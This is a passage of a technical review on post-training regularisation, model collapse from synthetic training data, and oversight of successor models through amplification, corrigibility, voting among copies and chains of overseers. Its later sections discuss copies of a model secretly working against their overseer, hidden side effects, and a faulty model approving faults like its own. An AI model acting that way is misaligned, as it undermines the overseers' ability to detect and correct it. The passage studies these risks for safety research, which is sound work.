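The ordinary method improved in every round with clean labels, but when 10% of the labels were reversed, it peaked in the second round and then declined. The decline was steeper on prompts from a different collection, from 57.4% to 51.1%.

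These results fit the argument about inherited errors, but they could have other causes. Every round added new wrong labels, which could have done damage with any reference. Fu and Xue's comparison doesn't include three rounds on the same data with the starting model as a fixed reference. The averaged reference also helped when all the labels were correct, so its benefit can't come only from removing label errors. A rival method that corrects the loss for wrong labels reached 65.9% at the 10% level, which suggests better label handling would solve part of the problem.

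### Training without a penalty

The case for staying near the starting model is weaker when a program can check the answer, because a correct solution to an equation is correct even if the starting model would never have written it. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that methods without a penalty rely on other measures for stability, including clipping and dynamic sampling, which skips prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

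Ackermann and colleagues compared the options on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one version, a program checked the answers and their format. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could see the right answer judged correctness. The table shows accuracy on test questions, measured by a program.

| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
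|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the program, the KL penalty made the smaller model worse and barely affected the larger one. With the judge, the larger model ended far below its starting accuracy when trained without the penalty. Both tests used the same questions, so most of the contrast must come from how easily the model could exploit the score. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of the KL penalty for these tests, and a better setting might have narrowed the gap between it and gradient regularisation.

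*Gradient regularisation* penalises sharp peaks directly instead of measuring the distance from any earlier model. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \gamma\, \|\nabla J\|^2$$

where $\nabla J$ is the gradient of the average reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The program calculates the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it and calculates it again to see how it changes. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost beside the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

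This method also beat both kinds of KL penalty at all three sizes on AlpacaFarm, with a win rate of 59.2% for the 3B model. But it doesn't protect against a broad error, such as a reward model overrating every long answer by about the same amount, because there is no sharp peak to avoid. It also doesn't protect behaviour that the reward leaves out, because nothing ties the model to its starting point.

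Even a perfectly accurate check can fail to measure the variety of a model's correct answers. Dymetman considers rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different correct answers. With a penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which keeps their proportions the same. As $b$ approaches zero, the ideal policy becomes the starting model with its wrong answers removed.

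A real model may not be able to reach that ideal, and then a very small penalty can lead to the wrong compromise. In one of Dymetman's examples, the starting model spreads its probability over three correct answers and two wrong ones. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the original mix of correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer in 88% of cases. The second policy scores higher on the objective once $b$ falls below about 0.064. Its lack of variety matters when people sample several answers and keep the best, because near-identical attempts tend to fail together.

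Liu and colleagues also found a small penalty useful for tasks with checkable answers. With $b$ set at only 0.0001, it helped keep the answers varied and the training stable. They suggest that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models that have just finished the first stage of training. Their own model had already learned to write coherent reasoning, so moving away from its starting point could do more harm.

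### Keeping the starting model among several references

A developer doesn't have to choose between the starting model and the latest one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution when the penalty is a weighted sum of divergences from several references. If the weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ add up to 1, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref},1}(y)^{\alpha_1} \cdots \pi_{\text{ref},K}(y)^{\alpha_K}\; e^{r(y)/b}$$

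The references combine by multiplication, so an answer has to be reasonably likely under all of them. An answer with zero probability under any reference also has zero probability under the new policy. The paper also covers a penalty with the divergence taken in the other direction, which combines the references by ordinary averaging, so an answer needs support from only one of them.

Applying this solution to resets shows what a permanent share for the starting model would do. Suppose the starting model always has weight $w$ and the latest model has the rest. If the latest model equals the starting model reweighted by $e^{c_i r}$, the next round gives

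$$c_{i+1} = (1 - w)\,c_i + \frac{1}{b}$$

With $w = 0$, the value of $c$ grows by $1/b$ every round, as with ordinary resets. With any positive $w$, it levels off at $1/(wb)$, which is the solution for a fixed penalty of strength $wb$.

In the earlier example, with $b = 0.5$ and equal weights, the bad answer's share would be 7% after one round, 17% after two and 25% after three. It would never go above 36%, whereas with ordinary resets it reaches 80% in the third round. A correct answer that started at 1% would have the same ceiling. The blended reference in TR-DPO has no such ceiling, because the starting model's share of it shrinks towards zero. These figures are theoretical and assume that every round reaches its optimum.

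### Matching the reference to the reward

The experiments used small models, mostly with 3 billion parameters or fewer, so they show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size in the largest current models.

| Setting | Choice that the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| A reward model or judge that the model can exploit | A fixed starting model, or gradient regularisation |
| An accurate reward and a long run that has stopped improving | Reference resets with a fairly strong penalty in each round |
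| Answers that a program can check reliably | A very small penalty or none, with a separate test of variety |
| Several rounds of training on preferences with some wrong labels | A reference that includes earlier models |
| A reward model retrained on the current model's answers | A reference that moves along with it |

The last row follows from the reason for the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a process in which developers retrain the reward model on the latest policy's answers, mixed with 10% of the older data, and then make that policy the new reference. The retraining also moves the region where the reward model is most reliable, whereas resetting the reference without new evidence leaves that region unchanged.

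A developer who resets the reference can still record the divergence from the starting model. In the worked example, the third-round penalty would use a divergence of 0.42 from the reset reference, while the divergence from the starting model would be 3.20. The larger figure is a reason to read some of the model's answers before starting a fourth round, though it doesn't show whether the model has improved.

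## Keeping original data when models train on model output

A model can drift if it trains on *synthetic data*, which is text or images that earlier models produced, even when no reward pushes it in any direction. Developers make synthetic data on purpose when human-made data runs short, and they also collect it from the web by accident. When each model trains only on the previous model's output, rare cases gradually disappear. Training on the original data as well slows or stops this loss, but it can't supply cases that the original never contained.

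### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The loss shows up even in a very simple model. Take a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a variance of 1. Draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The standard maximum-likelihood method sets the new variance to the numbers' average squared distance from their own mean. Any sample lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so with $n$ numbers the estimate is on average only $1 - 1/n$ times the right value. After $t$ rounds, the expected variance is

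$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

With $n = 100$ and $t = 100$, that is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37% of the starting value. Numbers more than two standard deviations from the mean made up 4.6% of the original distribution. In a normal distribution with the same mean and 37% of the variance, numbers that far from the mean make up about 0.1%.

A step check would help little here because the expected loss is 1% a round, while chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 14% in either direction.

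Even with the bias corrected, a typical chain still loses variance. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes each estimate right on average, so the average variance over thousands of chains stays at 1. But a 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves only 98% of the variance, so random changes tend to shrink it. After 100 rounds, half the chains would have less than about 36% of their original variance, while a few with very large variance would keep the average at 1. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the variance eventually falls to zero with probability 1, even with this correction, if the sample size stays fixed. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single chain is what matters in practice, because nobody can afford to train a large model many times and average the results.

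Rare cases disappear first. If a case makes up one in 1,000 of the data and the next data set has 1,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that it contains none. If it does contain none, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data gives the case a probability of zero, and the case cannot return in later rounds. Unlike the Bayesian learners whose chains settled on a shared prior, such a model has no prior that could restore the case. Real language models generalise, so they seldom give anything a probability of zero, but they are also unlikely to keep producing what their data lacks.

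A small amount of original data makes a large difference. If ten of the 100 numbers in each round come from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its starting value, no matter how many rounds follow.

### The experiment that drew attention to collapse

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a paper in *Nature*. They divide model collapse into two stages. In the early stage, a model loses information about rare cases. In the late stage, its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

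In their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2. They then gave the model each 64-token block of the training set and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial data set as large as the original. The next model trained on that data set and wrote another, and so on for several rounds. They ran the whole experiment five times.

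The measure of damage was *perplexity* on real test articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. With no original data after the first round, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When a random 10% of the original data went into every round, performance got only slightly worse. The comparison is imperfect because the models that kept some original data also trained for ten passes instead of five.

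The decline is easier to see in the samples. Given a passage on the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, though its dates were inconsistent. The ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition didn't help. It led the models to choose less suitable words and doubled their perplexity compared with the original.

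Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the loss because it looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones. They also threw away most or all of the original data at every round, which a developer who keeps old data sets wouldn't do.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared *replacement*, where each round's synthetic data replaces all earlier data, with *accumulation*, where it is added to the original data and all earlier synthetic data. They calculated the difference exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs.

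Let $e_i$ be the new error that random noise adds in round $i$. The first model trains on real data and has error $e_1$. It then generates the second batch, which carries both its own error and some new noise, $e_1 + e_2$. Under replacement, the second model learns from that batch alone and inherits both errors. By round $n$, the error is

$$e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n$$

The noise in different rounds is unrelated, so the expected squared errors add up. If each round adds $E$, the total after $n$ rounds is $nE$.

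Under accumulation, the second model averages the two batches:

$$\frac{e_1 + (e_1 + e_2)}{2} = e_1 + \frac{e_2}{2}$$

The third model averages three batches and ends up with $e_1 + e_2/2 + e_3/3$. Each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, so its noise counts for less. The expected squared error after $n$ rounds is

$$E\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

This sum stays below 2 however many terms it has. Its first term is 1, and each later term, $1/i^2$, is less than $1/(i-1) - 1/i$. Those differences add up to $1 - 1/n$. As $n$ grows, the sum approaches $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression.

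Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could be the real reason it works. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third approach, in which the latest model generates a completely new data set as large as the accumulated one. The table shows the expected squared error as a multiple of the first round's:

| Rounds | Replacement | Replacement with a growing data set | Accumulation |
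|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

More synthetic data slows the growth, but only keeping the original stops it.

They found the same pattern in small language models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so the "original" data here was itself machine-made. What matters is that it came from outside the loop. The table gives the loss on test stories, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity:

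| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, replacement | Round 4, growing replacement | Round 10, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| The same, at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

For the 9-million-parameter model, ten rounds of replacement raised perplexity from about 6 to 18. The increase was far larger at the lower temperature, but temperature hardly mattered with accumulation.

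The loss even fell slightly under accumulation, but later models also trained for longer, so the drop doesn't show that they learned anything from the synthetic stories. In a test on a fifth of the stories, repeating the original data worked better than adding synthetic data. Accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28 by the fourth round, while three passes over the original stories alone brought it to 1.99.

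Accumulation didn't fully protect rare features in images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly from round to round. The generated faces continued to vary in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

The outcome also depends on whether later models train on all the data. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of using real and synthetic data. In one, both kinds of data accumulated but each model trained on a sample of fixed size, and the models gradually degraded. Each sample contains less original data than the last because the pool it is drawn from keeps growing as synthetic data is added.

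### When half the new data is synthetic

A stable error is still a poor result if the error could be falling instead. In the regression example, a developer who ignored all the synthetic data and kept the first model would have an error of $E$, not $1.64E$. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, then ask what happens if some real data arrives in every round, mixed with synthetic data that nobody can tell apart from it.

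Let $a$ be the synthetic share of each new batch. If a learner estimates an average by giving equal weight to all the data so far, its expected squared error after $t$ rounds shrinks roughly as

$$\frac{1}{t} \ \text{ if } a \le \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{1}{t^{\,2(1-a)}} \ \text{ if } a > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If at least half the new data is real, halving the error takes about twice as many rounds, as it does with clean data. If 90% is synthetic, halving the error takes about 32 times as many rounds. When the synthetic share is high enough, giving extra weight to the first round's data works better than equal weighting.

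For tasks that involve choosing a label, the error may never go away. Suppose a certain kind of case makes up one in 100 examples, and the first data set has 100 examples. There is a 37% chance that the case is missing. If it is, the first model has to guess its label and may guess wrong. Whenever the case comes up later, its label comes from the model with probability $a$ and otherwise from the real world. Standard training picks the most common label for the case. After a wrong guess, if $a$ is 0.6, there is at least a 20% chance that wrong labels will always outnumber right ones. If $a$ is 0.9, the chance is at least 80%. Keeping the original data doesn't help, because the case was never in it.

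Amin and colleagues also give a method that does shrink the error towards zero, for any synthetic share below 100%. The developer runs the previous model on each new example and compares its answer with the label. If they differ, the label can't have come from that model, so it must be real. These disagreements show where the previous model was wrong, so the developer trains on them. The method assumes that real labels are always correct and that all synthetic labels come from a model the developer can still run, which is rarely true of text from the web.

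### Why some guarantees are more hopeful

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, reached a more encouraging conclusion. In their setting, too, real and synthetic data arrive together in every round and everything accumulates. They prove that the distance between the model's output and the true distribution shrinks at least as fast as

$$t^{-\min(p,\ 1-a)}$$

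apart from a logarithmic factor when the two exponents are equal. Here $p$ is the rate at which the same kind of model would improve on clean data. If the real share $1-a$ is larger than $p$, the synthetic data doesn't slow the rate at all. If it is smaller, the supply of real data sets the pace, but the model still improves.

The two papers agree about averages, where $p$ is ½ and 50% real data is again the turning point. They differ on labels because their learners treat mixed evidence differently. Wang and colleagues assume a model that reproduces the mixture in its data. If 40% of the labels for a case are right, the model gives the right one about 40% of the time, and each new batch of real data raises that figure. A learner that always picks the majority label never gives the right one in that case, so the correct labels have no influence on what it passes on. Low temperatures and beam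 search push a language model towards always picking the majority label.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter GPT model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. With no real data, the variety of its output fell almost to zero and its perplexity on real text steadily worsened. When 10% of each round's text was real and new to the model, its output stayed varied and its perplexity kept improving. The model was small and the run was short, and the theory doesn't directly cover the usual training objective for language models. Wang and colleagues also prove that if the real data is biased in a constant way, repeated training converges to the biased distribution.

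### Models that learn from one another

Web text includes the output of many models, so a developer's own data policy may not be enough. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) studies networks in which each model trains on the output of certain others. It defines a model as collapsed if the ratio of its error to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data grows without bound.

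Wu and colleagues define a stable source as one that never changes, such as a supply of real data or a model that has stopped training. A model that keeps learning without data from a stable source, either directly or through other models, drifts without limit. They prove that this model collapses, and so does every model that learns from it, directly or through others. In one example, three models train only on each other's output. A fourth trains on real data plus some output from one of the three, and it collapses even if most of its data is real.

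This result describes what happens after infinitely many rounds. Suppose the unanchored model's squared error grows by $E$ in every round, as in the regression example, and its output makes up 1% of the fourth model's data. It then adds about $0.01^2$ of its squared error to the fourth model's, so this contribution takes around 10,000 rounds to reach $E$. With a 50% share, it takes four. The theorem is therefore most useful as a warning about large sources whose training data nobody has checked.

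### What strong model collapse requires

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, report that as little as one synthetic example per 1,000 can cause collapse. Taken alone, that sounds as if keeping original data were hopeless. The mathematics is less alarming. They study regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data and split the error on real test data into three parts:

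$$\text{error} \approx B + V + \zeta$$

$B$ and $V$ are the usual errors from a model's limitations and from random noise in its data. The extra term $\zeta$ comes from the mismatch between the synthetic data and the real world. As the data set grows relative to the number of inputs, this term approaches

$$\zeta \approx a^2 \times \text{mismatch}$$

where $a$ is again the synthetic share. It doesn't shrink as more data comes in, so the error stops improving at some point above zero. That is what "collapse" means here. With $a = 0.001$, the remaining error is a millionth of the mismatch, and with $a = 0.5$ it is a quarter.

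The result holds only if the synthetic share stays above zero, the mismatch persists, and the developer trains on the mixture without correcting for it. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the mismatch shrinks because each new model produces better synthetic data than the last. Dohmatob and colleagues found that the problem is often worse in larger models, although it may be milder in very large ones. They also show that a more elaborate way of mixing the data can reduce the problem, but this requires the supply of real data to grow at least as fast as the synthetic data.

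Accumulation therefore avoids collapse as Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it, because the error stays bounded. The bounded error would still count as collapse if collapse meant that more data stops helping. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of which conflict, and argues that public discussion has reduced them to a single oversimplified threat.

### Verifying synthetic data

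Information can also enter the loop through a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as running a program or working out a sum. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) reports that verifying synthetic data can prevent collapse, and that a proxy measure it proposes strongly correlates with performance.

A verifier doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a model gets 70% of answers right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

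$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = 91\%$$

The next model then learns from better data than the first one produced. If the verifier accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the share of right answers would stay at 70%.

A filter can only remove examples, so it can't restore a rare case that the model has stopped producing, and it can speed up the loss of rare cases. Suppose 5% of the correct answers are of an unusual kind, and the verifier accepts 60% of those but 95% of the ordinary ones. After five rounds of filtering and retraining, the unusual kind makes up only 0.5% of the accepted answers, even though all the unusual answers are correct. A verifier trained on the same data as the model is especially likely to reject answers the model rarely produces.

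Dohmatob and colleagues note that there is still no rigorous study of how well filtering works. The case for filtering is strongest in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and weaker for essays or medical notes, where nobody can list all the acceptable answers.

### What to archive and how much to use

Suppose an insurer trains a model on 50,000 customer letters and plans to use that model's output to train the next one. It should keep all the original letters, unedited, with their dates and sources. A random 10% sample would save space but probably lose some rare cases. If only five letters concern flood damage to boats, the sample has a 59% chance of containing none of them. If storage or privacy rules prevent the insurer from keeping every letter, it should keep all the rare ones and sample the common ones.

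The original data also has to be available at every stage of training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied systems that first select the most useful variables and then fit a model to them. They used 71 biological samples, each with measurements of 4,088 genes. When the labels came from earlier models, the first stage discarded variables that real labels would have kept. Using the real labels in the second stage couldn't recover those variables.

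No experiment gives a share of real data that is safe for every task. In the two Wikipedia experiments, 10% real data in every round was enough to prevent severe damage. The theory gives a reason to aim for at least half real data when a model has to pick a single answer and the synthetic labels are unchecked. For a single round of training from scratch, the best evidence is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When there was plenty of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster.

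The type of synthetic text mattered too. Kang and colleagues also had a model write textbook chapters from keywords and outlines. Training on a mix of one-third chapters and two-thirds web text eventually beat training on web text alone, but a mix with two-thirds chapters did worse. The proportion mattered less for the rephrased text, perhaps because each passage was based on a human-written original.

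Whatever the share of real letters, it should apply to each training run. If the insurer starts with 50,000 real letters and adds only 50,000 synthetic ones each round, the real letters make up half the collection after one round and 5% after 19. The insurer also needs new real letters, because the original ones can't include types of claim that arose later.

### Tracking sources and testing rare cases

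The easiest time to record where a text came from is when it enters the collection. For synthetic text, the record should list the model, the prompt and any check that the text passed. It should also list the model's training data, as far as it is known, because Wu and colleagues' results show that indirect sources matter. Text that a person drafted and a model polished needs its own label because it is neither entirely human-written nor entirely synthetic.

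For text with no record of its origin, developers have to rely on statistics. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) compares a collection with a reference sample written before generative AI became common. Its score combines vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much several small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The score ranked collections fairly well by how much synthetic text they contained, even when that text came from types of model not used to develop it. But a simple way of setting the threshold flagged clean text four times as often as intended, and fixing this required better calibration. The tests were small and in English, and they didn't show that removing flagged text produces a better model, so a high score is a reason to inspect a source, not to delete it automatically. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*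 (Xie and Hu, 2026) also describes filtering by watermark, a hidden pattern that some models leave in their output, but this misses text from models that don't use one.

The insurer should set aside a test set of real letters that never goes into training, with plenty of rare cases such as unusual claim types, uncommon names, minority dialects and exceptions to general rules. Average scores hide failures on these cases, since a model that fails completely on 0.1% of letters loses only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. With 100 letters of one type and accuracy near 90%, chance alone moves the score by about three percentage points, which can hide a small loss in a single round. Comparing each model with the first one, as in a chain test, makes these losses easier to see because they add up over the rounds.

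Xie and Hu list some warning signs that can be detected without a labelled test set: the most common words become more probable, the number of different phrases falls, and performance on rare names drops early.

Tests should cover what a model generates as well as the inputs it can handle. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with faces, the model trained on accumulated data could still accurately reproduce a photograph of someone wearing glasses, but it had stopped generating faces with glasses. Those generated faces became training data for the next model.

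## Models that train or supervise their successors

A model can shape its successor by writing its training data, and it can also help people judge the successor's answers when these are too hard for them to check alone. For example, a city official may not be able to tell which of two designs for a metro network is better. If the official judged every new model without help, they would reject improvements they couldn't recognise. If each model judged the next one instead, this limit would disappear, but errors could pass from one model to the next.

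The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a compromise called *iterated distillation and amplification*, in which a person's judgement stays part of every round and only that person's assistants change.

### How the cycle works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use the comparison of two transit designs as an example:

1. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as cost, reliability and which neighbourhoods each design serves, and gives each to a copy of the current model.
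2. The person weighs the answers and decides which design is better. This is the amplification step, because the team can do more than one copy of the model.
3. Developers train a new model to give the team's final answer directly. This is the distillation step.
4. Copies of the new model become the assistants for the next round.

If $H$ is the person and $X_n$ the model after $n$ rounds, then

$$X_{n+1} = \text{Distil}\bigl(\text{Amplify}^{H}(X_n)\bigr)$$

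At first the model answers at random, so the team is no better than the person alone. Later the person mostly coordinates copies of the model. The team doesn't have to be efficient, since even a 10% advantage over a single copy gives the new model something to learn from.

The person's way of dividing questions and weighing the answers stays fixed, including value judgements such as how much disruption a cheaper line is worth. It works like an unwritten specification. But the person sees only what the assistants report, so if every assistant leaves out the same risk, the same judgement will lead to a worse decision.

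*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the assistants also inspect the model itself whenever it changes.

### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small computing problems. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to find where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. For 40 applications, the team has the model compute the result of 20, then another 20 from there.

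A hand-written program took the person's place. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the program's decisions so that they didn't have to run the program for every training question. They had to keep retraining this model because the assistants' answers kept changing.

The method learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

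Some features of the design helped limit errors. The program could look up simple facts, such as where one application sends an item, instead of asking the model, and it could return a question mark when the assistants' answers were inconsistent. The assistants also ran on an average of the model's weights over about 1,000 batches, similar to the blended reference in TR-DPO. Early tests suggested that this averaging made training more stable.

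Errors still grow with the length of the problem. Suppose that training adds an error rate of $s$ at every level of difficulty. The team can work out two or three applications from looked-up facts alone, so the model's error there is just $s$. Each doubling then needs two correct answers from the level below, which gives at most

$$s,\quad 3s,\quad 7s,\quad 15s,\quad 31s$$

for the five levels up to 63 applications. With $s = 0.1\%$, the limit at the top level is 3.1%. This is Hu and colleagues' bound on image edits with $L = 2$. More training can lower $s$, and with it the errors at every level.

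The experiments show that a model can learn from a target that changes as the model improves. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can divide real questions this way. The researchers could also check every model against known right answers, which nobody could do for the metro network.

### The case for self-correcting successors

Christiano's argument that errors needn't build up depends on *corrigibility*. *Corrigibility*, his June 2017 essay, describes a corrigible system as one that helps people find and fix mistakes in it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

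Most systems with goals of their own would prefer successors that share those goals. If such a system has learned a distorted version of what people want, its successors will probably inherit it. A corrigible system would instead prefer successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would want the next system to know them better. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because small missteps lead back to the path. The overseer's preferences act as an attractor, and the first system only has to start within its basin, the surrounding region from which systems return to it.

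As a toy example, suppose that, as in Hu and colleagues' bound, each successor inherits a fraction $r$ of the gap between its predecessor's goals and the overseer's, and adds a new error $s$. Suppose also that systems correct themselves only while the gap is below 0.25. With $s = 0.02$ and $r = 0.9$, a gap starting from zero levels off at 0.2, so the systems keep correcting themselves. With $r = 0.95$, the gap heads toward 0.4 and passes 0.25 in the 20th generation, even though it never grows by more than 0.02 in one generation.

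Christiano concedes that some small changes to a system could take it out of the basin, and that a system that has learned to be corrigible may fail in unfamiliar situations. Corrigibility is also fragile if the system cooperates only because it shares people's long-term goals, since a slight difference in those goals could make it an opponent.

Critics of the argument point out that nobody has a reliable measure of corrigibility. Training can reward a system for accepting a correction but can't directly reward it for having the right reason. Critics also doubt that a corrigible system would stay that way as it learns and reflects. In terms of the toy calculation, they question whether $r$ is below 1 and whether anyone could tell.

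### Voting among copies

Amplification also makes rare failures more common. Suppose that each copy of a model has a 1% chance of working against its overseer, and that one such copy is enough to spoil the answer of a team of ten. The failure rate is then 9.6% after one round and 63% after two.

Christiano's remedy, which he calls *reliability amplification*, is to replace each copy with a group of three. The three discuss the question, each proposes an answer, and they vote. If two sound copies can always agree on a good answer, the group fails only when at least two of its members do:

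$$3\epsilon^2(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon^3$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the failure rate of one copy. If $\epsilon$ starts at 1%, a team of ten such groups fails 0.3% of the time after one round and 0.03% after two. If it starts at 5%, the rate rises to 7% and then 13%. In this example, the failure rate falls when it starts below about 3.5% and rises when it starts above that.

The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but copies of one model are likely to fail on the same questions. If a model gets a particular question wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote among three copies gets it wrong 65% of the time. The copies also need to be similar in ability, since one much cleverer copy could sway the other two. When a question has many good answers, the copies that are working properly may not agree on one. Each group is also slower than a single copy because discussion takes time. Christiano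 hopes that alternating the two kinds of amplification will produce a net gain in both ability and reliability.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI safety, replied to the proposal in 2018. He accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, but doubted that an inexact one would be. It is much easier to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube than to check that it does nothing else, such as sending out hidden phone signals. Little is lost if the copy is only slightly duller than the person, but if all anyone knows is that people can't tell the two apart, the copy could differ in any way that people fail to notice.

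Yudkowsky also argued that a team of trustworthy members isn't necessarily trustworthy. If each member handles a small piece of a calculation that nobody understands as a whole, their good intentions don't control the result.

Another of his examples concerns checking against something outside the training loop. A program plays Go a little better when it has more time to compute. Developers train a new program to reproduce the conclusions the old one reaches with extra time, then repeat the process. If the original program's method of using that time stops producing improvements at some point, further rounds won't produce a champion, because nothing in the loop measures who wins.

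Christiano agreed with much of this. He didn't expect perfect imitation, and he accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thought people would eventually reach good enough answers that way. To catch hidden side effects, he was relying on a smarter overseer with access to the weaker model's internal workings, and on methods for preventing rare but serious failures. He said he would be largely convinced that the approach was doomed if someone proved either one impossible. In *Prize for probable problems*, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence against the approach.

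Experiments could settle part of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano's view holds only if people can divide hard questions into manageable ones, overseers can notice the faults that imitation introduces, and corrections outpace new errors. Yudkowsky's pessimism is justified only if some dangerous faults escape every available overseer, or if the person cannot understand the assistants' combined work. The 2018 experiments offer little evidence either way, because they used problems that divide neatly and leave no room for a hidden purpose.

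### Chains of overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats supervision as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system. The researchers used four games: Mafia (in which some players hide their identity), debate, finding backdoors in code, and wargames. Each player gets an Elo score for each game, as in chess, and the difference between two players' scores predicts each one's chance of winning. The researchers found that a model's score in a game is flat while the model can't do the task at all, then rises roughly in a straight line with its general ability, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps.

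They then analysed chains in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. A chain makes each gap smaller but adds more chances to fail. With a gap of $d$ points and a built-in advantage of $v$ points for the overseer, the standard Elo formula gives the overseer's chance of success as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d - v)/400}}$$

In this simplified illustration, the first overseer and the final system are 400 points apart, and the chain works only if every step does:

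| Steps in the chain | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 93% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 37% | 90% |

If the overseer has no advantage, adding intermediate models makes things worse. If it has one, a short chain works better than either direct oversight or a long chain. Engels and colleagues likewise calculate the best number of levels and identify conditions under which chains succeed. The table doesn't account for the danger that a faulty model gets through and becomes the overseer of the next model, where it may approve faults like its own.

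### Traits that pass through unrelated data

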